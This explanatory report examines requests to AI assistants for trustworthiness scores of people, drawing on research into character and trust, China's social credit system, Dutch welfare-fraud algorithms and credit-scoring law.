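# How AI assistants should handle requests to score people's trustworthiness

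## What is a trustworthiness score, and when is an assistant asked for one?

A trustworthiness score is a number, rank or label for how far others can rely on a person. Lenders have scored borrowers for decades, and online marketplaces show star ratings beside their sellers. Producing such a score used to take a company with data and a formula. Now anyone can paste a document or a list of names into a general-purpose AI model (an assistant, for short) and ask what it makes of somebody. Four examples give an idea of the range:

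- A landlord supplies links to six applicants' social media accounts and asks for a ranking from most to least trustworthy.
- A manager asks for a ranking of staff by loyalty, using their messages in the company's chat system.
- An online marketplace asks for a fraud-risk score for each seller, worked out from orders, refunds and complaints.
- A parent pastes in two references that a babysitter has supplied and asks whether they look sound.

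Only the marketplace uses the word "score", but a place in a ranking is also a score. So is the answer the parent will get, because "these look fine" puts the babysitter in one of two categories.

### Record, prediction and verdict

The same trustworthiness score can stand for a record of someone's past conduct, a prediction of one outcome, or a judgment of their character. These need very different amounts of evidence.

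"This tenant paid late twice last year" is a record, and the tenant can use bank statements to show whether it is true. But records can easily become the basis for profiling. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, a European advisory body on data protection, give the example of a speeding fine. Issuing the fine purely on a speed camera's evidence isn't necessarily profiling. It becomes profiling if the authorities monitor the driver's habits over time and set the fine according to repeat offences and other recent violations.

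Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lists "reliability" and "behaviour" among the things a profile might cover. Under the Article 29 Working Party's reading of the definition, an activity can still be profiling when a human is involved. Sorting customers by age to get an overall picture of the customer base is not profiling, because nobody draws a conclusion about an individual. All four requests look like profiling under this definition, or come close to it, so the term is not much help in telling a harmless request from a harmful one. The GDPR allows profiling that has a lawful basis and follows its data protection principles.

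Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, studied systems that predict a future outcome for an individual and use the prediction to make a decision about them. They distinguish the construct, which is what the decision-maker cares about, from the target, which is what the system predicts. The lender Upstart, for example, cares about creditworthiness but predicts repayment or future salary. Similarly, the marketplace cares about fraud but can only count complaints, and an honest seller with a bad courier will get many complaints.

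Two predictions can also be equally accurate for different reasons. *Is your model predicting the past?* (2022) uses loan default as an example. One model might draw on the borrower's behavior, while another relies on historical associations between repayment and demographic factors. A borrower can influence the first model's prediction by behaving carefully, but not the second's.

Any prediction used to flag people as risks will also flag some who would have caused no problem. These false positives can be numerous even when the system sounds accurate. Suppose 100 of a marketplace's 10,000 sellers are fraudsters, and the score flags 90 of them along with 5% of the honest sellers. The flagged group then contains 90 fraudsters and 495 honest people. These figures are invented, but something similar happens whenever the bad outcome is much rarer than the system's mistakes. Wang and colleagues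 cite a Dutch welfare-fraud algorithm, introduced in 2013, that led to wrongful accusations against 30,000 parents. Many of the decisions were based on incorrect data, and the parents had no recourse. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over it.

A verdict on character is the broadest claim, because calling someone dishonest describes how they behave with money, with friends and at work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) covers a long dispute over whether most people have traits that broad. The philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris argued that they do not. They accepted "local" traits, meaning that a person tends to act the same way whenever the same kind of situation recurs, but doubted that behaviour carries over from one kind of situation to another.

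One of the oldest findings on the sceptics' side comes from Hartshorne and May, who reported in 1928 that children's honesty in one situation correlated with their honesty in another at only about 0.20. Honesty in one setting therefore accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in the other. Newer studies give more support to the idea of character. *Moral Character* (2025), a psychology handbook chapter, includes work by Meindl and colleagues, who followed college students for nine days. A student's honesty, compassion or fairness at one moment correlated with the same trait later that day at between 0.35 and 0.74. When the researchers pooled each half of the study, the two halves correlated at between 0.66 and 0.97. Relying on the students' own reports is a weakness, but another team that coded snippets of people's speech also found sizable consistency.

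So the strong sceptical view seems wrong, and an observer can learn about someone's character. This takes many observations, spread over time and preferably across settings. The landlord has only a few dozen posts, which the applicants wrote for their friends.

People can be expected to ask for the verdict anyway. According to *Moral Character*, people forming an impression of someone look for moral information ahead of information about competence or sociability, and they give it more weight. A landlord who first wonders whether an applicant will pay the rent can easily end up asking what sort of person the applicant is.

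### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Character is only part of what makes a person trustworthy. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), the standard account in management research, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that they will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Trustworthiness is a quality of the other party and has three parts.

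Ability is the set of skills that gives a person influence within a specific domain. Someone may be excellent at technical analysis but hopeless with an important customer, so it makes sense to trust them with the analysis and not the customer. Benevolence is how far the truster believes that the person wants to do them good, leaving aside any profit motive. Integrity is the truster's perception that the person sticks to a set of principles that the truster finds acceptable. The principles have to be acceptable because someone who always puts profit first is also sticking to a principle, but most people would not call that integrity.

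Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues use the example of an employee choosing a mentor. One candidate is highly able and known for integrity but has no particular attachment to the employee, who might therefore hesitate to admit a mistake to them. Another is kind but lacks ability, and so may not know who in the company should hear about what, which could do real damage to the employee's career. They also describe a highly able manager who treats other people badly but is generous to one favourite. They leave open whether the favourite should trust this manager, and think the answer depends partly on how trusting the favourite is by temperament.

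A single trustworthiness score can hide differences in ability, benevolence and integrity. Suppose a parent rates two babysitters out of ten on each. One gets 9 for ability, 3 for benevolence and 6 for integrity, and the other gets 3, 9 and 6. Both average 6, but the first is competent and doesn't care much for the child, while the second is devoted and wouldn't know what to do if the child choked. Weighting the parts differently would separate the two scores, but the right weights depend on the job. *A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025), which builds on the same three parts, notes that ability may matter most for technical work, and integrity for sensitive or ethically charged tasks.

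Benevolence is also hard to score because it is a relation between two people. The able manager is benevolent towards one employee and not towards the rest, so there is no single figure to report. Mayer and colleagues expect evidence of benevolence to arrive late. Early in a relationship, the truster can learn about integrity from third parties, but learns about benevolence mainly by dealing with the person. An assistant reading about a stranger cannot get past that early stage. This affects the manager's request, since the model treats loyalty as part of benevolence. Loyalty is separate from ability, so an employee who is very good at the job may still be about to leave.

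### Five features of a request

Requests for trustworthiness scores differ in what the score rates, where the data came from, who uses the score, what follows from it, and whether the person being scored knows about it and can object.

A product called Predictim illustrates all five. According to Privacy International's *Predictim offers US parents risk analysis of babysitters*, American parents began paying $24.99 in November 2018 for a scan of a prospective babysitter. The journalist Drew Harwell described a case in which Predictim's software scanned thousands of a 24-year-old candidate's posts on Facebook, Twitter and Instagram. It rated her at "very low risk" of being a drug abuser, but gave her 2 out of 5 for bullying, harassment, being "disrespectful" and having a "bad attitude", without explanation. The mother considering her had believed she was trustworthy, but began to doubt it.

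Predictim mostly rated character, and a "bad attitude" is hard to disprove. Its data came from a part of candidates' lives that had little to do with childcare. NDTV reported that Facebook sharply limited the company's access because it bans developers from using personal data to evaluate people for hiring or eligibility. The user was one parent and the consequence was one job, which is relatively modest. Candidates knew about the scan because they had to grant broad access to their accounts, but it is not obvious how they could have responded to an unexplained score of 2 out of 5.

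The four requests appear below in the same format. Some entries are guesses at the usual case, because people rarely tell an assistant everything.

| Request | Object of the rating | Source of the data | User of the score | Likely consequence | Knowledge and chance to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | General trustworthiness | Social media | One landlord | A home, or a refusal | Probably neither |
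| Manager | Loyalty | Workplace messages | The employer | Promotion, pay or dismissal | Unclear |
| Marketplace | Risk of fraud on the site | Activity on the site | The marketplace, for all sellers | Suspension or delayed payment | Depends on the site's rules |
| Parent | Soundness of two references | The babysitter | One family | One job | Knows of the references, perhaps not of the assistant |

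The features interact, so a crude score can do more damage in a shared database, where it can keep affecting someone, than when one parent reads it and forgets it. Airbnb's patent *Determining trustworthiness and compatibility of a person* covers the database version. It describes a method for computing a "trustworthiness score" from web pages, social media posts and public records, using traits that include "badness" and neuroticism. The score can also change with the scores of people who trust the person. Airbnb lists lodging, ride-sharing, babysitting and online payments among the services that might use such a system. The patent doesn't prove that the system has been used, and Airbnb declined to comment on the patent's uses, according to accomnews' *Neurotic, narcissistic?* (2020).

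Using data from one area of life to decide something in another is also central to the legal definition of social scoring.

### Who is involved, and what an agent changes

Up to four parties are involved when an assistant scores someone. The developer trains the model and sets general rules for it, without seeing the particular case. The operator is a business that builds a product on the model, such as a tenant-screening website, and knows what the product is for. The user makes the request. The rated person is usually absent, though they are the most likely to know that a post was a joke or a complaint was false.

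One party can fill two roles. The marketplace is both operator and user if it builds its own scoring tool. An applicant who asks an assistant how their own rental application will look to a landlord is both user and rated person. Most of the worries about whether the rated person knows about the score and can object to it then don't apply.

It also matters how much of the work the assistant does. In an ordinary chat, it judges what the user shows it. The parent picks the references, and if the parent leaves one out, the assistant can't tell. An assistant that also searches, uses tools or acts is an agent, and it chooses the evidence as well as judging it.

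Airbnb's patent predates today's agents, but its components give a fair idea of the extra steps. A data collector searches for the person's name, email address, phone number and similar details. An identification matcher checks whether each document is about that person. An information extractor keeps the relevant passages, such as one comment by the person on a page with ten comments by other people. Each of these steps can fail before the system scores anything, and errors are especially likely for someone with a common name.

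An assistant may also act on the score it produces. The Article 29 Working Party contrasts two online loan applications. In one, a human decides whether to grant the loan after looking at an automatically produced profile. In the other, an algorithm decides and delivers the answer with no meaningful human assessment beforehand. The GDPR places further restrictions on the second kind of decision when it has legal or similarly significant effects. A landlord who reads an assistant's ranking, opens a few of the posts and then phones the applicants is still making the decision. If an agent ranks the six applicants and emails five rejections by itself, nobody may ever notice that the worst post was written by someone else with the same name as an applicant.

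## What happened when governments rated their citizens?

The best-known government attempt to rate people's reliability is China's social credit system, a loose collection of schemes that record whether people and companies meet their obligations, and reward or punish them accordingly. The State Council, China's central government, published the plan in 2014. *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards* (Engelmann, Chen and colleagues, 2019) quotes one of the plan's goals as "making it hard for the discredited to take a single step". Dutch authorities used scores more narrowly, to find people who might be cheating on their benefits. Both countries' experience contributed to the European Union's later ban on some kinds of social scoring.

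### No single score

Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, describes China's social credit system as highly fragmented, barely digitalised and mostly concerned with businesses. The government does not give every citizen a score that rises and falls with everything they do, although many people outside China believe it does. Creemers (2018), in *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems*, examined Chinese government documents and found many central and local initiatives with a shared logic, and no artificial intelligence making the decisions. The full paper, *China's Social Credit System* (2018), calls the system "a relatively crude tool".

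In Verfassungsblog's *Untrustworthy* (2019), Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who has translated many of the rules, divides social credit into financial credit reporting, much as in other countries; the enforcement of laws and regulations, mainly through blacklists; and moral education, where a few dozen local governments have experimented with points. Daum says that no high-level legal document mentions a social credit score. But Brussee finds one reference, from late 2016, when the State Council proposed to "explore" a scoring system for personal integrity. He says the authorities tried something like it in a few cities and didn't like the result.

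The belief in a national score has a few likely sources. Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* points to how English speakers often translate the Chinese term for credit reporting as "credit scoring". Creemers thinks many journalists mistook Sesame Credit, a private company's score, for the government's system.

### Blacklists and joint punishment

The blacklist is the part of the system with real force, and a person is either on it or off it, with no numerical score. Creemers counted more than a dozen blacklists at the central level, and provinces run many more. In *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System*, Engelmann, Chen and colleagues (2021) searched the official platforms of 30 provincial-level regions and found 273 blacklists, along with 154 "redlists" of people and companies that had behaved well. Most dealt with law enforcement and the regulation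 of industry. When Covid-19 broke out, local authorities quickly added lists for people who broke the pandemic rules.

Under joint punishment, one agency puts someone on a list and other agencies add their own penalties. In Daum's example, the food regulator blacklists a company for selling tainted food, and the listing can then count against an application to run a securities business. Creemers adds that the penalties are meant to be disproportionate, because they come on top of the ordinary punishment for the offence. Joint punishment has both marks of social scoring, because it can lead to worse treatment in unrelated areas of life and to treatment out of proportion to the behaviour.

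Some lists penalise people only in the setting where they misbehaved. In August 2018, the civil aviation authority's list barred 946 people from flying for a year for conduct that clearly matters to an airline, such as smoking on a plane or boarding with a fake passport. The flight bans that made social credit famous come from a different list, which the courts keep for people who don't comply with judgments. More than 40 government departments and organisations help to enforce the court list, according to Creemers, and the consequences extend to jobs and loans.

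### From an unpaid judgment to a flight ban and back

An invented case shows how the court list works under the rules of China's Supreme People's Court. A court orders a shopkeeper, Mr Zhao, to pay a decorator 80,000 yuan, and he doesn't pay.

1. The decorator asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court sends Zhao a notice that tells him to pay and warns him about the blacklist.
2. The court looks into his assets. It can list him if he is able to pay and refuses, or if he hides property. Simply being too poor to pay is not supposed to be enough.
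3. The court publishes his name and shares the listing with other agencies and companies. It also restricts his spending, so that he can't buy plane tickets, travel on the faster trains or stay in expensive hotels. It can impose this restriction on debtors it hasn't blacklisted, too.
4. Zhao tries to book a flight. The booking system matches his identity number and rejects the purchase.
5. If he thinks the listing is a mistake, he can ask the court to correct it. The court has 15 days to review the request. If it refuses, he has 10 days to go to a higher court, but he stays on the list in the meantime.
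6. Once he pays, the court has three working days to take him off.

This procedure is fairly sound in principle. The list records a specific failure, a court has already heard the dispute, and Zhao can end the punishment himself. Even the flight ban has some connection to the debt, since money for a plane ticket could go to the decorator. Restrictions on work are harder to defend, because a debtor without a job is less likely to pay.

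Practice can be worse. Human Rights Watch reported that a court ordered Li Xiaolin, a lawyer, to apologise to someone, then considered his apology insincere. AiPlusInfo's *China's Social Credit System*, retelling the story, says that Li found on a work trip that he couldn't buy a plane ticket home, and that he couldn't apply for a credit card either. Records can show whether someone has paid 80,000 yuan, but whether Li was truly sorry was a judgment of his character, and he could hardly have proved that he was.

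### Points in the cities

The city schemes come closest to the popular idea of social credit. Suining, a county in eastern China, began giving residents points in 2010. According to Brussee, it reportedly deducted points for petitioning the government and for comments online. Suzhou planned penalties for people who missed reservations or cheated in online games. Rongcheng deducted points for littering and jaywalking, and Creemers notes that a poor status there could shut someone out of government jobs and contracts.

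Critics inside China, including some official media, argued that these schemes unlawfully restricted people's legal rights or scored behaviour that had nothing to do with credit. By 2019 the central authorities had made clear that cities could not use scores to penalise citizens. Rongcheng changed its rules in 2021 so that residents had to apply to take part and could be rewarded but not penalised. Brussee compares the remaining schemes, which have few users, to an airline's loyalty programme.

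The most detailed study of a points scheme gives a less reassuring picture. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied a city of one million people, which they call "Meritown" to keep it anonymous. They read its 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, and carried out more than 100 interviews between 2019 and 2022. A Stanford research centre summarises the work in SCCEI's *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*. Every adult started with 1,000 points and could move between eight levels, from AAA to D. AAA residents got perks such as cheaper heating, while those on D faced police monitoring. The rulebook had 389 rules, of which 265 were penalties. Some of the values were:

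| Behaviour | Points |
|---|---|
| Helping with Covid-19 control | +100 |
| 300 hours of volunteering | +50 |
| Not wearing a mask during the pandemic | −10 |
| Working as a private tutor while teaching in a public school | −20 |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 |
| Abusing a family member | −50 |

Someone who abused a family member lost no more points than someone whose business failed, and could get back to 1,000 points by volunteering. A neighbour, an employer and a bank would each want to know which of these things had happened, but they couldn't learn that from the total.

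Meritown's scheme only partly fits Daum's 2019 description of local schemes as deducting points for breaches of legal obligations. Existing law covered about two thirds of the punishable behaviours, but the rest were moral and social matters that the local government had not regulated before. The scheme also had 71 "severe" offences that immediately lowered a person's level. A quarter of these were political, and two thirds of the political ones involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. Officials found it easy to adjust the points to suit whatever campaign was under way.

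The rules also treated rural and urban residents differently. Rural residents faced 28% of the penalties, compared with 12% for urban residents, and had access to only 6% of the reward opportunities, compared with 48%. A farmer and a city dweller with equally good habits could therefore end up with different scores.

It is hard to say how common such schemes are. Fu and Hou count at least 62 local pilots, including those that only keep lists. Liu and Rona-Tas count 19 cities, out of about 330, with local systems that combine behavioural data with rewards and punishments.

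### Sesame Credit

Sesame Credit is a voluntary score from Ant Financial, an affiliate of the online shopping company Alibaba. Many of Alibaba's customers had no credit history, so the company looked for other signs that buyers and sellers would keep their word. The score is also a loyalty scheme. Good Authority's *What do people in China think about 'social credit' monitoring?* (2019) lists low-interest loans, easier bike and car hire and faster visa applications among the benefits of a high score.

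Nobody outside the company knows exactly how it calculates the score. One executive suggested that somebody who buys nappies would seem more trustworthy than somebody who plays computer games all day. Sesame later denied that purchases affect the score. Creemers stresses that a low score brings no sanctions, although customers with low scores miss the perks.

China's central bank refused to license Sesame as a credit-scoring business. Sesame and seven other companies instead became shareholders in a new company, Baihang Credit, alongside an industry association that the central bank oversees. Baihang received the first such licence in February 2018.

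### What the records reward and punish

Engelmann and colleagues collected 194,829 records from Beijing's official social credit website in 2018 to find out what the government treats as good and bad behaviour. They found no scoring mechanism. Companies with debts made up 98.2% of entries on the main blacklist, and most entries in a separate register of penalties were for traffic violations.

The blacklist entries explained what the person or company had done and usually cited a law. Each record also had a button for disputing it, with room for 2,000 Chinese characters. The redlists honoured star taxi drivers, tour guides and volunteers, but none of their entries explained why the person had earned the title. This difference may exist because the blacklists reused legal records that already contained explanations, or because the government would struggle to pay out if everyone knew how to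 win a reward.

The researchers also read 20 official stories about honest citizens in detail. In a typical one, somebody finds a wallet, returns it and turns down a reward. The story then describes this person as self-disciplined, helpful and responsible. Engelmann and colleagues call this a "virtue cascade". The stories present this leap from one act to a whole character as common sense, although the research on honesty warns against it.

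### Public support

Surveys in China find high approval of social credit. Genia Kostka, a professor of Chinese politics in Berlin, surveyed 2,209 people online between February and April 2018, using a sample designed to represent internet users aged 14 to 65. She reports in MERICS's *China's social credit systems are highly popular* that 80% approved, 19% were neutral and 1% disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people were especially keen. Kostka thinks this is because they benefit most from perks such as deposit-free hire and see the schemes as protection against fraud and unsafe food.

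Some of this approval may reflect caution about criticising the government in a survey. A bigger problem is that many respondents were probably thinking of Sesame Credit. More than 80% had used a commercial scheme, but only 7% knew they were part of a government one, and even in pilot areas only 11% knew. Their approval of a scheme that waives bike deposits is weak evidence that they would accept a blacklist.

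Another survey, which SCCEI summarises in *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*, also found more support among advantaged groups, but less among Communist Party members and others close to the state. Liu, who ran the survey, suggests that they may resent the extra scrutiny. This makes sense given the Meritown rules, which penalised government staff for playing cards at work.

In a 2019 experiment with 750 students at three elite universities, Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao tested how learning about China's social credit system affected support for it. SCCEI describes the experiment in *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. One group received no extra information. The others read about the system keeping order (for example, by punishing a drunk driver), punishing a critic of the government, or doing both. Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about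 repression lowered support by 12%, while learning about order made no difference.

The effect was larger among students who got their information only from state media. This fits the team's finding that only 2.8% of 646 state media reports were negative. Elite students aren't typical, so the size of the drop may differ in the general population. But the experiment shows that some of the support depends on people not knowing about the political uses. At least 10 local governments had rules for punishing petitioners or protesters.

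In the same project's national online survey of 2,028 people, 62% said they would look differently at a friend with a low score, or hesitate to think well of them. So a score can affect how people treat each other even if no official acts on it.

### Did the schemes change behaviour?

The case for social credit starts with real problems. Chinese courts have struggled to enforce their judgments, and food scandals and fraud have damaged trust. In Kostka's survey, 76% of respondents saw a general lack of trust in society as a problem. A public list of defaulters lets people see whom they are dealing with and gives debtors a reason to pay.

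The evidence that China's blacklist works is weak. Engelmann and colleagues found that in over 40% of the official stories they coded about bad behaviour, the threat of the blacklist made someone comply immediately. But officials choose which stories to publish, and they have no reason to publicise debtors who ignored the threat. China's national credit information centre reported that about 3.5 million defaulters had met their obligations by the end of 2018. That figure doesn't show how many would have paid anyway after a court froze their bank accounts. A fair test would compare similar debtors with and without a listing, or courts that adopted the list at different times.

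As for the local schemes, people in Kostka's survey reported changing their behaviour in only a few areas, such as mobile payments, online shopping and obeying traffic rules. These changes are self-reported, and a large effect is unlikely because few people knew about the government pilots, and people can't try to improve a score they have never heard of.

The court list has probably made some debtors pay, though nobody can say how many. There is much less reason to think that points have made anyone more honest. In *From Datafication to Data State*, Cheung and Chen make the more basic criticism that the system judges people out of context and leaves them little room to defend their autonomy. This criticism applies more strongly to Meritown than to a list of unpaid judgments.

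### The rules since 2025

China has kept social credit and tried to make it more uniform. On 31 March 2025 the Communist Party and the State Council issued a guideline with 23 measures, which the State Council says aims to cover all types of entities under unified rules. The penalties it describes fall heavily on businesses. *China's Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* (Interesse, 2025) lists bans that stop seriously dishonest companies from receiving government funds or tax incentives and from issuing securities. *Further clarify the scope of public credit information inclusion* (GMT8 Press, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the government published a catalogue of 13 categories of information that authorities may record and a list of 14 punitive measures.

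The biggest improvement for people with a bad record is a set of rules on "credit repair", in force since 1 April 2026. Wugang Social Credit Office's *关于转发《信用修复管理办法》的通知* (2026), a notice to local departments, reproduces the full text. The rules give people and companies a right to repair their credit, with some exceptions, and sort bad records into three grades. Minor records normally stay off public websites, ordinary ones appear for three months to a year, and serious ones appear for one to three years.

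After the minimum period, a person who has put the matter right can apply to have the record taken down. Applicants should normally get a reply from the website within 10 working days, and the authorities can't charge a fee. The authorities must also stop sharing the record and lift the related penalties. The national website, Credit China, will generally no longer display bad records about individuals, whereas in 2018 Engelmann and colleagues could read the full names of people on Beijing's lists.

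The central bank did something similar for borrowers. Under the People's Bank of China's *中国人民银行关于实施一次性信用修复政策有关安排的通知* (2025), the national financial credit database hides overdue debts from 2020 to 2025 of up to 10,000 yuan each if the borrower paid in full by the end of March 2026, and borrowers did not have to apply.

China still has no national social credit law. The government published a draft in November 2022, but NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law* still listed it as not enacted in January 2026, and the State Council's (2026) summary of the year's legislative priorities, published in May, doesn't mention it. Meanwhile, cities have kept making their own rules. In July, Chaoyang, in the north-east, got approval for regulations that define social credit as how far people and organisations act honestly and meet their legal and contractual duties (full text in Chaoyang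 Municipal People's Congress' *朝阳市社会信用条例* (2026)).

### Dutch welfare-fraud scores

Dutch authorities had a more modest aim than China's. They couldn't check every person on benefits, so they wanted to check those most likely to be breaking the rules. This is a legitimate purpose, and a score that worked would also spare honest people pointless investigations. Three Dutch systems show how much can go wrong with this approach.

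**Childcare benefits.** The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, ran the algorithm behind the false accusations against some 30,000 parents. The algorithm gave applications a risk score and sent the riskiest to an official for a manual check. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority later found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International, which investigated the system, noted that the official received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The official therefore had little information besides the score to base the check on.

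Much of the harm came from what the tax authority did next. Under its all-or-nothing approach, a family could have to repay everything it had received, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing document or a small unpaid contribution. Officials also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which ruled out an ordinary repayment plan. In one operation, they stopped payments to around 300 families because they suspected the childcare agency the families used.

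The Netherlands' highest administrative court abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law in 2019. In December 2020, a few weeks before it resigned, the government offered at least €30,000 to each recognised victim. A more accurate algorithm would have reduced false accusations, but a parent who had made a small mistake would still have faced a ruinous bill.

The System Risk Indication, or **SyRI**, could combine up to 17 categories of government data, including work, tax, housing, education, debts and benefits. Authorities used it on particular neighbourhoods, mostly poor ones. The software searched for combinations that suggested fraud and produced a "risk report" on an address, which investigators could follow up. It didn't automatically notify the people in the report.

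Civil society groups and two individuals took the state to court over SyRI. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a good reason to use new technology, but they objected that the state had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, so nobody could check whether the system was discriminating against people in poorer areas. The government didn't appeal, and SyRI ended.

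The court didn't need to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone, and there is no count of its false positives like the one for the childcare scandal. There is also little evidence of benefit. The newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported in 2019 that SyRI's projects had not uncovered any new fraud.

From 2017 to 2021, the city of Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model used 315 inputs and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* obtained the model and its training data and published their analysis in 2023. The score depended partly on a person's age, sex, parenthood, command of Dutch, the length of their last romantic relationship, and a caseworker's opinion of the person's ability to influence others.

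One input, poor Dutch language skills, is a stand-in for a migrant background, so the model could discriminate by origin without using nationality. The software also ignored the content of caseworkers' written comments and counted only whether a comment existed, so praise and criticism could have the same effect. The journalists also found that the model was only somewhat better than picking people at random. A high score could lead to an intrusive investigation of someone's home and finances, which put their income at risk.

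Rotterdam's Court of Audit had examined the city's algorithms in 2021 and warned that this one could produce biased results. The city stopped using it that year. The auditors also criticised Rotterdam for not evaluating whether its algorithms worked better than the methods they had replaced. The city could have found out by investigating a random sample of recipients as well as those with high scores, and comparing how much fraud it found in each group.

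## How does credit scoring work, and what do its rules protect?

Credit scoring is probably the best-understood kind of trustworthiness score, because lenders have tested it for decades. Credit scores are easier to test than Rotterdam's welfare scores because every borrower a lender approves either repays or doesn't. Rotterdam never found out whether its scores worked better than random checks. Credit scoring also has the oldest rules. The United States passed its main credit reporting law in 1970, when reporting companies were selling information about people's drinking and marriages as well as their debts.

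### From repayment odds to points

To build a scorecard, a lender sorts past borrowers into good and bad by a fixed rule. For example, it might classify borrowers as bad if they fell 90 days behind within two years. A statistical model, often logistic regression, then estimates how each fact in a borrower's file changes the odds of a good outcome. Odds of 30 to 1 mean that 30 borrowers repay for each one who doesn't.

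The lender converts the odds into points with a formula:

score = offset + factor × ln(odds)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which turns every doubling of the odds into the same number of points. Suppose the lender wants 600 points to stand for odds of 30 to 1, and wants 20 more points for each doubling. Those two choices settle the rest:

- factor = 20 ÷ ln(2) ≈ 28.85
- offset = 600 − 28.85 × ln(30) ≈ 502

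Odds of 60 to 1 then give 502 + 28.85 × ln(60), or about 620 points.

The model adds up its estimates on the logarithmic scale, so each fact in the file is worth a fixed number of points. An invented applicant, Ms Ortiz, might score like this:

| Item | Change in ln(odds) | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value, including the offset | 2.80 | 583 |
| No missed payments in two years | +0.70 | +20 |
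| Uses 85% of her card limit | −0.45 | −13 |
| Oldest account is nine years old | +0.35 | +10 |
| Total | 3.40 | 600 |

Her chance of default is 1 in 31, or 3.2%. If she had missed a payment and the model's estimate for that were −0.70 instead of +0.70, she would have 560 points and a 12% chance of default.

The same increase in credit score can lower the risk of default by different amounts, depending on the starting score. Going from 600 to 620 lowers the chance of default from 3.2% to 1.6%, while going from 540 to 560 lowers it from 21% to 12%.

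The lender still has to choose a cut-off, which depends on how much it earns from repaid loans and loses on defaults. If it earns $100 on each loan that is repaid and loses $1,500 on each default, it breaks even at odds of 15 to 1, which correspond to a score of 580. It therefore refuses someone with a score of 560, although 88% of people with that score would repay. The refusal may make business sense, but it is a poor reason to think badly of the applicant.

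The points also don't depend on why someone paid late. A borrower who lost a job and one who ignored the bill lose the same 40 points. The reason hardly matters to the lender, because the money is missing either way, but it matters a great deal to anyone who reads the score as a measure of honesty.

Even lenders can't check all their predictions, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. If a lender wrongly turns down most self-employed applicants, few self-employed borrowers enter its data, and the mistake can go unnoticed for years. The lender could detect it by approving a small random sample of applicants who score below its cut-off.

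### Scorecards and loan officers

Scores tend to do better than the usual alternative, a person's judgment. *Rise of the Machines*, by Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, reports a randomised experiment in American car lending that compared loans underwritten by an algorithm with loans underwritten by people. The algorithm's loans were 10.2% more profitable and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk applications, but the algorithm did better on riskier and more complicated ones.

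*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) similarly found that the automated system used by Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders, predicted defaults more accurately than human underwriters did. The system would also have approved more borrowers from groups that lenders had underserved. Freddie Mac's own staff did most of the research, so some caution is reasonable.

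However, automation doesn't remove racial gaps. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher mortgage rates than other borrowers with equivalent risk. On mortgages backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the gap was about as wide at online lenders as at other lenders.

*How Costly Is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) also showed that widely used American credit scores predict default less precisely for historically underserved groups, mainly because of thin files, meaning credit reports with little in them. If Ms Ortiz had a single account that was six months old, her score would have to be near the average for people with files like hers, however careful she was. A better formula wouldn't help much, because her file would contain too little information. Blattner and Nelson estimated that making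 scores equally precise for everyone would remove roughly half of the disparity in mortgage approvals.

This is the best argument for letting lenders use more data, and some surprising data does predict repayment. *On the Rise of FinTechs* (Berg, Burg and colleagues, 2020) studied about 250,000 purchases from a German online shop that let customers pay later. It used traces that any website can collect, such as the customer's device type, email provider and time of purchase. In random pairs of one customer who paid and one who defaulted, these traces correctly ranked the payer as the safer customer 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.3% for a credit bureau's score.

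Data such as a phone's brand can help lenders predict repayment. The objection to using it is that the brand is partly a stand-in for income, and a customer can't usefully dispute it. Rent payments or bank transactions could fill out a thin credit file with facts that are relevant to borrowing and that the borrower can check.

### The Fair Credit Reporting Act

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) covers much more than credit. *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, Kistler and Bhaumik's 2026 lawsuit about job applicants' scores, recounts some of the Act's history. Senator William Proxmire, who introduced the bill, described a company with files on 45 million people. The files covered drinking, "marital discords", adultery and general reputation, and the company gathered much of this by talking to neighbours.

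Congress responded by defining "consumer report" broadly. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, the term covers any communication by a consumer reporting agency that bears on someone's creditworthiness, "character, general reputation, personal characteristics, or mode of living". The information must also be used, or be likely to be used, as a factor in deciding whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or another purpose that the Act allows. A score for "general trustworthiness" clearly bears on character and reputation, so whether it is a consumer report depends on who supplies it and what it is for.

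A consumer reporting agency can supply a consumer report only for a permissible purpose. These purposes include lending, insurance, employment and a legitimate business need in a transaction that the person started, such as an application to rent a flat. Curiosity about a neighbour is not a permissible purpose. An employer also needs the worker's permission.

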